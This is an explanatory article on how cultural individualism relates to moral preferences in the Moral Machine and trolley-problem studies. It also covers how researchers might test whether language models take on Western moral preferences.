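# Individualism, institutions and moral preferences, and whether language models take on the moral preferences of Western cultures

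## What is being compared: cultures, moral preferences and language models

Individualism is the degree to which a culture puts a person's own goals and rights before the claims of family or group, and collectivism is its opposite. Since the 1980s, psychologists have linked differences in individualism between countries to many other differences, from what people want out of a job to how they judge right and wrong. More recently, researchers have begun to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it in English and by Western authors, and people now ask them moral questions. Researchers want to know whether the models have picked up the moral preferences of the people who wrote the text.

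In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website to decide dilemmas such as whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill several people on a crossing, or swerve and kill one. They found that people from individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* ranks the United States 14th on this preference, China 113th and Japan 117th.

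Awad and colleagues suggest that cultures differ in how strongly they prefer saving more lives because they emphasize different values. Individualist cultures stress the distinctive value of each person, so every additional victim is a separate loss. Collectivist cultures stress the respect due to older members of the community, which would explain why they show a weaker preference for saving the young over the old in the same data. Experience of the law may also matter, for instance to whether people think a jaywalker deserves less protection than someone who crosses on green.

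In this literature, a moral preference is a measured tendency to choose one kind of outcome over another in a dilemma. Sparing more is the preference for saving the larger group when one of two groups must die. Preferences vary in strength, so two countries can both favour the larger group but differ considerably in how often they do so when that group is also older or crossing illegally. These preferences are measured from choices alone, so the reasons for the choices remain open.

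### How a country gets an individualism score

The best-known country scores come from a company's staff survey. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, joined IBM in 1965 and set up a personnel research department there. Between 1967 and 1973, the company collected about 117,000 questionnaires from its subsidiaries around the world. The questions covered salary, working conditions, job security and relations with the boss, mostly with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Hofstede noticed that the clearest patterns appeared when he averaged the answers by country. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but the countries ranked in the same order whichever group he used. He then grouped questions whose country averages rose and fell together, and turned each group into a scale from roughly 0 to 100.

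*New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) describes how Hofstede's individualism scale was built from six questions about work goals. A country scored as individualist if its IBM employees gave relatively more weight to having enough time for personal or family life, freedom to approach the job in their own way, and challenging work that gave them a sense of accomplishment. It scored as collectivist if they gave relatively more weight to training, good physical conditions such as ventilation and lighting, and making full use of their skills. Hofstede read the individualist goals as a wish for autonomy and self-fulfilment, and the collectivist goals as a concern with group welfare, security and belonging at work. The United States scores 91 on the scale, Great Britain 89 and Malaysia 26.

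Hofstede's concept of individualism covers more than attitudes to work. In his definition, people in an individualist society have loose ties and look after themselves and their immediate family. People in a collectivist society belong from birth to strong in-groups, often extended families, which protect them for life and expect loyalty in return. Critics have long doubted that six questions about work capture all this, and a consultancy that once carried Hofstede's name replaced the scores in 2023. Coverage is also uneven. Hofstede's 1980 book had scores for 40 countries. His 2001 edition added ten more, some with as few as 56 respondents, and other published scores come from later replications or expert estimates.

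Hofstede insisted that an individualism score describes a society, not any person in it. "Cultures are not king-size individuals", he wrote. A score of 91 for the United States does not mean that a given American is more individualist than a given Malaysian, and a correlation across countries need not hold among the people within any one of them. The warning is especially relevant to language models because a model answers a questionnaire as one respondent would, or as many nearly identical respondents would, but its answers are compared with national averages.

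### Surveys, maps and distances

The World Values Survey (WVS) comes much closer to a cross-section of each country than IBM's staff did. It repeatedly surveys representative national samples about their values and beliefs, mostly through interviews in people's homes. The questions cover family, religion, gender, trust and politics, among other topics. In one set, respondents rate on a ten-point scale how justifiable they find divorce, abortion or homosexuality. According to *WVS World Values Survey*, by the Center for Political Studies, successive waves since 1981 have covered over 120 countries with almost 90 per cent of the world's population. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to early 2022, and the eighth began in January 2024.

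Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, and Christian Welzel summarised its results on a two-axis chart, the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this second axis as how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, which is close to what Hofstede meant by individualism. Countries tend to move towards the secular and self-expressive corner as they grow richer and better educated, though they keep much the same positions relative to one another.

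The map also shows differences between countries that are often grouped together as "the West". Inglehart and Wayne Baker, in a 2000 paper that Komisarof and Akaliyski quote, called the United States a deviant case, with far more traditional values than any other equally prosperous society. They saw the Nordic countries at the leading edge of cultural change. A model that answered like Americans and one that answered like Swedes would both count as Western, but their answers on religion would be quite different.

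Much of the research on models uses another label, WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced it in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) to describe the people whom behavioural scientists usually study. They objected that researchers published claims about human beings in general from these samples alone. Henrich (2024) writes in *WEIRD* that over 90 per cent of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries, including 70 per cent from the United States.

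Henrich stresses that the label "WEIRD" does not divide the world into two kinds of society. He compares calling everyone else "non-WEIRD" to discovering penguins and then grouping the rest of nature, including cobras and robins, as "non-penguins". He also says that societies do not fall along a single scale from more to less WEIRD.

To say how far apart two populations are, and not merely that they differ, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a statistic from population genetics. Geneticists use it to measure how separate two breeding populations are. The borrowed version treats each WVS question as a position on the genome and each answer as a gene variant. For one question, the cultural distance between two countries is

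(H_total − H_within) / H_total

where H_within is the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers, and H_total is the same chance for two random people from both countries pooled.

Suppose a third of the people in one country answer yes to a question, and two thirds do in another country of equal size. Two people picked at random from the same country disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In the pooled population half say yes, so two people disagree with probability 1/2. The distance is (1/2 − 4/9) divided by 1/2, which is 1/9, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if both countries split evenly, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no. The overall distance is the average across all the questions. Muthukrishna and colleagues computed it from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries.

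The distance measure has an advantage over Hofstede's scales, which reduce each country to an average. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on his individualism scale, although opinion varies much more from person to person in Brazil. The distance measure captures such differences because it compares whole distributions of answers. Researchers usually measure the distance from the United States, but this distance has no direction, so two countries equally far from the United States may be just as far from each other. A large distance also does not by itself mean that a country is collectivist, because the questions cover religion, politics and trust as well as family.

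### How a language model comes by its answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text, and the training process adjusts its internal numerical settings to make correct predictions more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers teach it to respond as an assistant by training it on sample conversations and then rewarding the kind of answer that human raters, or another model working from written guidelines, prefer. A cultural leaning can enter at either stage, from the people who wrote the pretraining text or from the raters and guideline writers in post-training.

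Few developers publish the make-up of their pretraining text, but Meta did for its Llama models. English accounted for just under 90 per cent of the text for Llama 2 (2023), and Meta put the multilingual portion for Llama 3 (2024) at about 8 per cent. English is only a rough proxy for Western, since Indians and Nigerians write a great deal of it and Germans and Spaniards mostly write in other languages. Unequal access also skews the text towards Western writers. Atari, Xue and colleagues point out in *Which Humans?* (2023) that people outside the WEIRD countries are less likely to be literate or to use the internet. What they do write is also harder for AI companies to collect.

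### Three claims and a prediction

"Language models are culturally Western" can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The resemblance claim is that a model's default moral answers are closest to those of Western populations. The variation claim is that its answers change with the language of the question, or with a country named in it, in the same way that people's answers vary across languages and countries. The source claim is that the model's cultural leaning comes from its training text.

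Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A model might give the same answers to the car dilemma as Danes do, in every language, because Danish raters rewarded those answers in post-training. The resemblance claim would be true of it, but the variation and source claims would be false. A second model might answer like the Japanese by default because of its raters, but like Danes when asked in Danish and like Brazilians when asked in Portuguese. Only the variation claim would be true of this model. A third might learn from Japanese novels and newspapers and give the typical Japanese answer in every language. The source claim would be true of it because its leaning comes from the text it learned from, but it would neither resemble a Western population nor vary as people do.

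Each claim needs its own test. To test resemblance, researchers must compare the model's answers with those of many populations, because a match with Americans means little if the model matches Indonesians just as well. To test variation, they must change the language or the country and check the size and direction of the shift against real respondents. The source claim is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing models trained on different text, or the same model before and after post-training. It is easy to test one claim and then assert another. Atari and colleagues, for example, tested resemblance, including with questions from the WVS, and concluded that the bias they found was "most likely" due to training data from WEIRD populations. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiments did not test it.

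The human results on the car dilemma also give a testable prediction. If a model has absorbed individualist preferences, it should favour the greater number and the young more strongly than collectivist populations do. Choosing to save five people over one does not alone indicate which culture's preferences a model has absorbed, because people in collectivist countries tend to make the same choice.

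The prediction is based more on an observed pattern than on the meaning of individualism. Hofstede defined collectivism in terms of loyalty to one's own group, such as an extended family, but the people in front of the car are strangers to the respondent. His definition therefore doesn't imply how the respondent should choose between one stranger and five.

A model could also fit the prediction without resembling the people of any country. It might apply "save the most lives" without exception, and so favour the greater number more strongly than any of them do. The opposite mistake is possible with age. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled that cars must not choose between victims by personal features such as age. If a developer built that rule into post-training, the model would show little preference for the young. It would look collectivist on this measure,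 although respect for elders had played no part in its training.

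## The Moral Machine: 40 million choices about whom a car should save

The finding that people in individualist countries more strongly favour sparing the greater number comes from a single website, the Moral Machine. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three other institutions launched it in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and decided who should die. After a session, the site showed them which characters they had spared most and how their priorities compared with other people's. They could share these results with friends. By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

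Awad and colleagues needed this many choices because they wanted to vary many things at once. A typical survey tests one difference at a time, such as many people versus few, or young versus old. A real accident might involve a choice between three elderly passengers and one teenager crossing on red, so that a respondent has to decide which difference matters most. Combining all the differences gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary sample to cover.

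### How the website built its dilemmas

Each dilemma consisted of two pictures, one showing the car staying on course and killing one group, and the other showing it swerving and killing a different group. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They could open a written description, but could also answer from the pictures alone. The site began in English, and over the following winter the researchers added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

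A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random. The other twelve included two on each of six attributes: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. Three more attributes varied at random in every dilemma. These were whether a group would die if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing on green, on red or with no signal at all. That makes nine attributes. (A separate part of the site collected answers to the classic trolley problems.)

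According to the study's supplement, the two groups in an age dilemma were the same size and matched by sex, so the choice might be between two boys and two old men. In a number dilemma, the program put identical characters on both sides and then added one to four more to one side. A respondent might have to choose between a woman and an identical woman accompanied by a man and a girl.

The smaller group in a number dilemma therefore never had better members than the larger one. Someone who spared it must either have had another reason, such as keeping the car on course, protecting passengers or punishing jaywalkers, or not have cared much about number. The extra characters could also be criminals or pets, which gave some respondents less reason to save them. A country's low score for sparing more characters is not evidence that its people value one special person above five ordinary ones.

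### Turning choices into a score

To summarise the choices, Awad and colleagues used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure that political scientists had developed for surveys in which many attributes vary together. It is the change in the probability that a group is spared when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. For the number of characters, it can be written as

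AMCE = average over situations of [P(larger group spared) − P(smaller group spared)]

where a situation is one combination of the other attributes.

Suppose respondents in an invented country face 100 dilemmas between a larger and a smaller group of pedestrians, and only the crossing signal varies otherwise.

| Crossing signal | Dilemmas | Times larger group spared | Share sparing the larger group | Share sparing the smaller group | Difference |
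|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Green for the larger group, red for the smaller | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Red for the larger group, green for the smaller | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The AMCE is the average of the last column, (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.50. Pooling all 100 dilemmas would give 0.54 instead, since respondents spared the larger group 77 times and the smaller group 23 times. The pooled figure is higher only because dilemmas without a signal came up three times as often as either of the others. The real website also showed dilemmas without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues weighted the choices to stop the mix of dilemmas from affecting the result.

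Respondents always spare exactly one of the two groups, so the score can be converted back into how often they spare the larger one. If they spare it in a share p of the dilemmas, the AMCE is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A score of 0 means group size makes no difference, and a score of 1 means respondents save the larger group every time. The 0.50 in the example means they save it three times out of four.

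The AMCE is an average, so it can hide large differences between situations. In the invented country, people strongly prefer to save the larger group when it has the green light but have almost no such preference when it is jaywalking. In another country, people might show a difference of exactly 0.50 in all three rows. The two countries would have the same AMCE, although only people in the first let the law override the number of lives saved.

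The program assigned the attributes at random, so an AMCE measures a causal effect, such as how much changing the size of a group changes how often people spare it. But respondents were not randomly assigned to countries, so comparing AMCEs between countries provides weaker evidence of cause and effect.

### What respondents preferred

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger group in about three out of four dilemmas. They had moderate preferences for pedestrians who crossed legally and for people of higher status, and weaker ones for fit people and for women. They barely favoured pedestrians over passengers, and their weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with an AMCE of 0.06.

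The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Respondents spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They spared the criminal less often than the dog.

Nearly half a million users also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women over men, though the preference was stronger among women.

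Countries also differed in how strongly they favoured the larger group. In almost all of them, the AMCE for sparing more was between about 0.4 and 0.6, which means that respondents spared the larger group in 70 to 80 per cent of the number dilemmas.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They standardised each country's nine scores to show how far it was from the average on each one. An algorithm then merged the countries with the most similar moral preferences into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, producing a tree with three main branches.

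The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and within it the Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries form separate groups. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, China and Taiwan as well as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster had much weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of high status than those elsewhere, and respondents in the Southern cluster had much stronger ones. Southern respondents also stood out for their preference for sparing women and fit people, and they had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same preference for sparing people who crossed legally.

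The clusters match familiar cultural regions only roughly. Awad and colleagues divided the tree into nine groups and compared them with the nine cultural zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map. About 59 per cent of countries belonged to the most common zone in their group, well above the share produced by random grouping. But Brazil was grouped with Poland and Russia, and Vietnam and Tunisia with Britain and the United States. France is a Western country by any ordinary definition, yet its respondents answered more like Latin Americans than like Germans. A language model that matched French respondents would therefore fall in the Southern cluster, even though it matched a Western country.

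Language doesn't explain the clusters. Almost the same clusters appeared when Awad and colleagues kept only the answers of people who relied on the pictures and never opened the written description. They also point out that Spain falls in the Western cluster, next to Portugal, and not with the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. Speakers of the same language can therefore have noticeably different moral preferences, which complicates any test that uses the language of a question as a stand-in for a culture.

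### What goes with a country's preferences

Awad and colleagues then looked for national characteristics that correlate with countries' scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of countries on two measures. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The number of countries varies because each measure covers a different set.

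| Feature of the country | Preference | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede's score) | Sparing more | 87 | 0.50 |
| Individualism (Hofstede's score) | Sparing the young | 87 | 0.43 |
| Rule of law | Sparing those who cross legally | 122 | 0.30 |
| GDP per head | Sparing those who cross legally | 110 | 0.34 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing those of higher status | 98 | 0.41 |
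| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 104 | 0.29 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States in moral preferences | 72 | 0.49 |

Individualism has the highest correlation in the table, but a correlation of 0.50 still allows many exceptions. The study's supplement also gives a correlation of 0.47 between individualism and a preference not listed in the table, sparing humans over pets. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that individualists value human life more highly, though Hofstede's definition of individualism doesn't concern animals.

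The two results for individualism are related. Countries whose respondents strongly favoured the greater number also tended to favour the young strongly, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two preferences. Awad and colleagues explain each result separately, but both could arise because people consider the total years of life saved. Someone who thinks this way would prefer to save five people over one, and a child with 70 years ahead over a pensioner with ten.

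Respondents in some countries may have clicked more carelessly, but this is unlikely to explain much of the correlation between the preferences for number and for youth. Careless clicking pulls every score towards zero, so it would make the preference for humans over pets rise and fall with the other two. That preference has almost no correlation with either of them across countries (0.11 with number and 0.004 with youth).

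The World Bank's rule-of-law measure records how far people trust and obey the rules of their society, including its courts, police and contracts. Countries one standard deviation higher on this measure had AMCEs for sparing lawful pedestrians that were about 3.4 percentage points higher. Awad and colleagues presume that people in countries with weak institutions see rules broken more often and punished less, and so are more forgiving of a jaywalker. The three clusters hardly differ in their preference for sparing lawful pedestrians, so the differences must lie mostly between countries within the same cluster. The rule of law also correlates with the preference for sparing more lives, but the correlation is 0.23, less than half that of individualism.

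The researchers measured how far each country's moral preferences were from those of the United States by treating its nine scores as coordinates and calculating the straight-line distance. They compared this with the cultural distance that Muthukrishna and colleagues had derived from the World Values Survey. People in countries with values similar to Americans' also tended to make similar choices in the game. This is evidence that the game measured something about culture at large, since the survey has no questions about whom a car should save.

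The link between cultural and moral distance is weak, however. Cultural distance still predicted moral distance in a regression that controlled for geographic distance, but cultural and geographic distance together accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation. If a population, or a language model, answers surveys as Americans do, that is only weak evidence of how it will choose in a car dilemma.

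Moral distance from the United States correlated even more strongly, at 0.58, with a genetic measure of how recently two populations shared ancestors. The measure uses genes that have no effect on behaviour. The researchers take it as a sign of shared history, since populations that separated more recently have had less time to develop different customs.

Awad and colleagues also ran regressions with several social, political and economic measures together, to check whether one was standing in for another. They report that the results hold with these controls. That makes it less likely that a link with one measure is only a side effect of another in the same regression, but the controls can't remove the influence of anything that nobody measured. The researchers say they "do not attempt to pin down the ultimate reason or mechanism" behind the correlations. All research that compares countries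 in this way faces the problem of whether the differences between them can show a cause.

None of the characters was a relative or friend of the respondent, a gap that matters particularly for individualism. In the published article, the researchers defend this choice by saying that their earlier work had found no strong effect of such ties. In the accepted manuscript, they add that this earlier work "only reached out to American respondents". Their evidence on the ties that should matter most to collectivists therefore came only from the United States, one of the most individualist countries in the world.

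### Who took part

The respondents were volunteers who had heard about the website and wanted to play. Most of those who answered the survey were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and about 27 per cent were women. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample does not represent any country's population, but argue that it is close to the internet-connected, technically minded public that will buy driverless cars first. They add that samples of this kind would be almost impossible to recruit in other ways, and that the match between their results and known cultural regions would be surprising if the data were unreliable.

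"The Moral Machine Experiment" tested whether its unrepresentative sample had skewed the results for the United States. It used census data to divide Americans into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education. It then gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones. Nearly all the preferences kept their order and changed little, apart from the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians.

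This is reassuring about the American averages, but the researchers acknowledge two limits. The method assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine thinks like one who doesn't, and they applied it to only one of the 130 countries. Accurate figures for Americans aren't enough for a comparison between countries, because the site's visitors may have been unusual in different ways in different places. Most people in a rich country could easily have found the site, but visitors in a poor country were probably richer, better educated and more familiar with Western media than their neighbours.

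Such differences could distort the correlations in either direction. If internet users in different countries resemble one another more than the general populations of those countries do, the study understates how far cultures differ. But selection can also create a correlation where there is none. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues suggest that wealthy people may have been especially over-represented among visitors from economically unequal countries. The link between inequality and sparing people of high status might then exist only because rich respondents spared people like themselves.

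The smallest samples also give imprecise estimates. A country could enter the analysis with 101 respondents. If each completed one session, together they faced about 200 number dilemmas, and an AMCE based on 200 choices is uncertain by roughly 0.12 in either direction. The whole range between countries is only about 0.2, so the rank of a country with so few respondents is very unreliable. Random error also tends to weaken correlations, so the true link with individualism may be somewhat stronger than 0.50.

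### Forced choices and the wish for equal treatment

The Moral Machine had no "neither" option, so a visitor who thought that a car should ignore sex, age and status still had to choose between a man and a woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this format had produced some of the preferences it was supposed to measure. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one attribute at a time. Half had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

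With only two options, respondents gave much the same answers as Moral Machine players, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did so for men and women, and about 80 per cent did so for children and the elderly. Group size was the only attribute for which equal treatment was not the most popular answer, as more people wanted the car to save the larger group.

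In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose this option for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve, while the other also considered personal features such as age and sex. Almost 90 per cent chose the first.

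Bigman and Gray use a thought experiment to show why this matters. If the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. People can lean slightly one way when forced to choose without endorsing that preference as a policy.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues (2020) agreed that the way researchers ask affects what they find, and conceded that visitors could not state a wish for equality. They made three points in defence. First, the two options in every dilemma differed in at least two ways, so someone who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide on other grounds. If millions of people had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero, but it was 0.49.

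Secondly, they objected to the wording of the new option. The first two answers in Bigman and Gray's main study mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could have been worded just as accurately as the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that in the second study, where the wording was less attractive, the share choosing equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

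Their third point was based on previously unpublished data. After a session, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. On the age slider, for instance, a baby stood at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant that age should not count. The researchers analysed the final positions for 585,531 users. For sparing humans, sparing more, sparing the young and sparing the lawful, most users left the slider clearly to one side, and the middle was not the most common position. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. The two methods gave clearly different results only for status, where people favoured those of higher status in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment on the sliders.

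The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each one started at a position the site had estimated from the user's own choices, rather than in the middle. People tend to stay near a starting point, so the sliders may have reproduced the choices to some extent. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating the analysis with only the users who had moved the relevant slider, and they found the same pattern. But those users had just seen a summary of their choices or made 13 of them in a row, unlike Bigman and Gray's respondents.

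People favour the larger group with every method: forced choices, choices with an option for equality, and sliders. The preference with the highest correlation with individualism is therefore also one of the best supported. The results for age conflict. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to ignore age, yet most slider users wanted it to favour the young.

The dispute over age also affects how to interpret the difference between countries. The weaker preference for the young in collectivist countries may come from respect for the old, a stronger wish to treat everyone alike, or both. Forced choices can't distinguish between these explanations. Including an option to treat everyone equally could, but Bigman and Gray offered theirs only to Americans and Britons, and the reply combined slider users from all countries.

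## Trolley problems across countries, and the rival explanation from social ties

In the car dilemmas, someone dies whatever the car does, and staying on course saves the larger group about as often as swerving does. A dislike of intervening therefore has little effect on the score for sparing more people. In trolley problems, which philosophers have debated since Philippa Foot's 1967 article on abortion, the only way to save five people is to do something that kills one. A respondent who refuses may care about the number of deaths as much as anyone else, but believe that killing is wrong.

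Trolley problems are therefore a useful second test of the individualism explanation. If people in individualist countries count every additional victim as a separate loss, they should also be more willing to sacrifice one person to save five, unless their attitudes to killing outweigh this effect.

### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

The Moral Machine website had a separate "Classic" mode with three trolley problems. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers 70,000 people gave in ten languages between June 2017 and March 2019. In each problem, a man in blue sees an empty railway wagon rolling towards five people.

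In Switch, he can divert the wagon to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, and the wagon stops only because it hits the one person standing there. In Footbridge, he can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path. Respondents saw all three problems in random order and chose what the man should do.

The death in Switch is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge the victim's body stops the wagon, and the man must also use his own strength against the victim. Loop falls in between, because the body again stops the wagon but the man only flips a switch. Many people find it hard to say whether he intends the death. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that someone only foresees is easier to justify than a harm used as a means.

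On average across countries, 81 per cent of respondents chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Smaller studies had already suggested this order. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments in many laboratories, collected answers to the three problems in 19 countries. In 17 of them, respondents found the sacrifice more acceptable in Switch than in Loop, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11.

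Awad and colleagues conclude that the order probably comes from basic features of human thinking rather than cultural norms. If so, a language model that rates Switch most acceptable and Footbridge least could have learned that order from text written anywhere, so the order doesn't show which culture's moral preferences the model reflects.

Among countries with large samples, approval fell by about the same amount from Switch to Loop. It fell about twice as much from Loop to Footbridge, and this second drop varied most between the countries with the largest samples, where chance should matter least. Cultures therefore seem to differ in how strongly they object to pushing someone to their death, even if they all object to it more than to flipping a switch.

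### China, Russia, Britain and the United States

Most earlier studies compared one or two Western countries with China or Russia. In a 2012 survey of about 1,000 people per country, Ahlenius and Tännsjö found that 81 per cent of Americans but only 52 per cent of Chinese would act in Switch. In Footbridge, the figures were 39 and 22 per cent. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) also found that Chinese participants were less willing than British ones to act in Switch. The most common reason the Chinese participants gave was that they had no right to intervene.

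Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act in each problem. The Chinese gave lower ratings in Switch, but the groups hardly differed in Footbridge, perhaps because few people in either group would push. The samples were also poorly matched, since the English participants averaged 40 years old and the Chinese 27.

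Psychologists often class Russia as collectivist, although it is not East Asian. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) found that Russians were less accepting of sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons in all three problems. But the larger survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö had found no such gap between Russians and Americans. If Chinese respondents reliably differ from Americans but Russians don't, collectivism in general is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

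The choice of countries has also exaggerated the contrast between East and West. Awad and colleagues found that Americans were among the most accepting respondents in the West, while Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least accepting in Asia. Vietnam had the highest acceptance of the Asian countries in their data, so a study that compared Vietnam with Austria, for example, might reach quite different conclusions.

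Few studies of moral dilemmas have looked outside industrialised societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, describes one that did, in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good.

The level of acceptance also depends heavily on who answers and how researchers ask the question. In one of the trolley experiments that Klein and colleagues repeated, 71 per cent of participants thought it permissible to redirect a train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17 per cent thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. The second figure is 34 percentage points below the average for Footbridge on the Moral Machine website, a difference twice as large as the gap between Americans and Chinese in the 2012 survey. The website asked what the man facing the choice should do, whereas Klein and colleagues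 asked what was permissible.

Awad and colleagues suggest that their respondents' youth may explain the high figure, since other research found that 45 to 60 per cent of people born after 1990 accept sacrifice in such cases. Of the roughly 20,000 respondents who filled in a survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. National averages from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a language model's answer could look more or less "Western" depending on which study it is compared with.

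### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues tried to explain the differences between countries with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where it is low, people have lifelong ties and few chances to replace them. Relational mobility overlaps with individualism, since Hofstede described individualist societies as having loose ties. But relational mobility is about people's opportunities to change their relationships, while individualism is about whether they put their own goals or their group's first.

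Relational mobility scores were available for 23 of the 42 countries. The table compares these scores with the share of respondents in each country who chose to sacrifice the one person. The 95 per cent interval is the range of correlations reasonably compatible with the data.

| Problem | Correlation in 23 countries | 95 per cent interval | Correlation in Asian countries only |
|---|---|---|---|
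| Switch | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Loop | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Footbridge | 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.83 | 0.93 |

All three correlations are higher than the 0.50 between individualism and sparing more in the car dilemmas, but their intervals include 0.50 and the two studies cover different countries and choices, so the comparison doesn't show that relational mobility is the better predictor. In regressions, the link with relational mobility held in all three problems with controls for individualism, GDP and religiosity. Relational mobility therefore seems to be more than a stand-in for individualism, although 23 countries is a small sample for separating four national characteristics that often go together.

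The result also depends mostly on the Asian countries. The reported statistics imply that only six of the 23 countries were Asian. These six cover the lower half of the relational mobility scale, while the rest are bunched near the top on both relational mobility and acceptance of sacrifice. Any other characteristic that put the six in roughly the same order would correlate almost as well with acceptance of sacrifice. Even the correlation of 0.83 for Loop among these six has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.98.

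Latin America could help to separate the two explanations, because its societies tend to have high relational mobility, meaning that people can form new ties easily, but low individualism scores. Latin Americans should therefore accept sacrifice readily if relational mobility matters, but not if individualism does. Mexicans were more accepting than Canadians, as one might expect from relational mobility, but Brazilians, Argentinians and Colombians were less accepting than Canadians.

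### Why refusing to sacrifice might protect a reputation

Awad and colleagues base their proposed explanation on experiments on trust. People see those who endorse sacrifice in a trolley problem as less trustworthy and are less likely to choose them as partners. Someone who would kill one person to save five might also abandon a friend to help a larger number of people.

A bad impression does more harm where it is hard to make new friends. Someone with an unpopular opinion can't easily find others who share it, and alienating a friend or colleague may do lasting damage. People there therefore learn to be cautious and have more reason not to say that they would sacrifice the one person. Over time, the idea may become morally unthinkable to them.

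This last step is needed to explain the website's results. Respondents answered on their own computers and phones, where friends and colleagues would not normally see their choices. If people in low-mobility societies had only learned to hide their willingness to sacrifice, many could have revealed it there. The explanation works better if social pressure changes what people believe, or if they answer private questions as they would public ones, out of habit.

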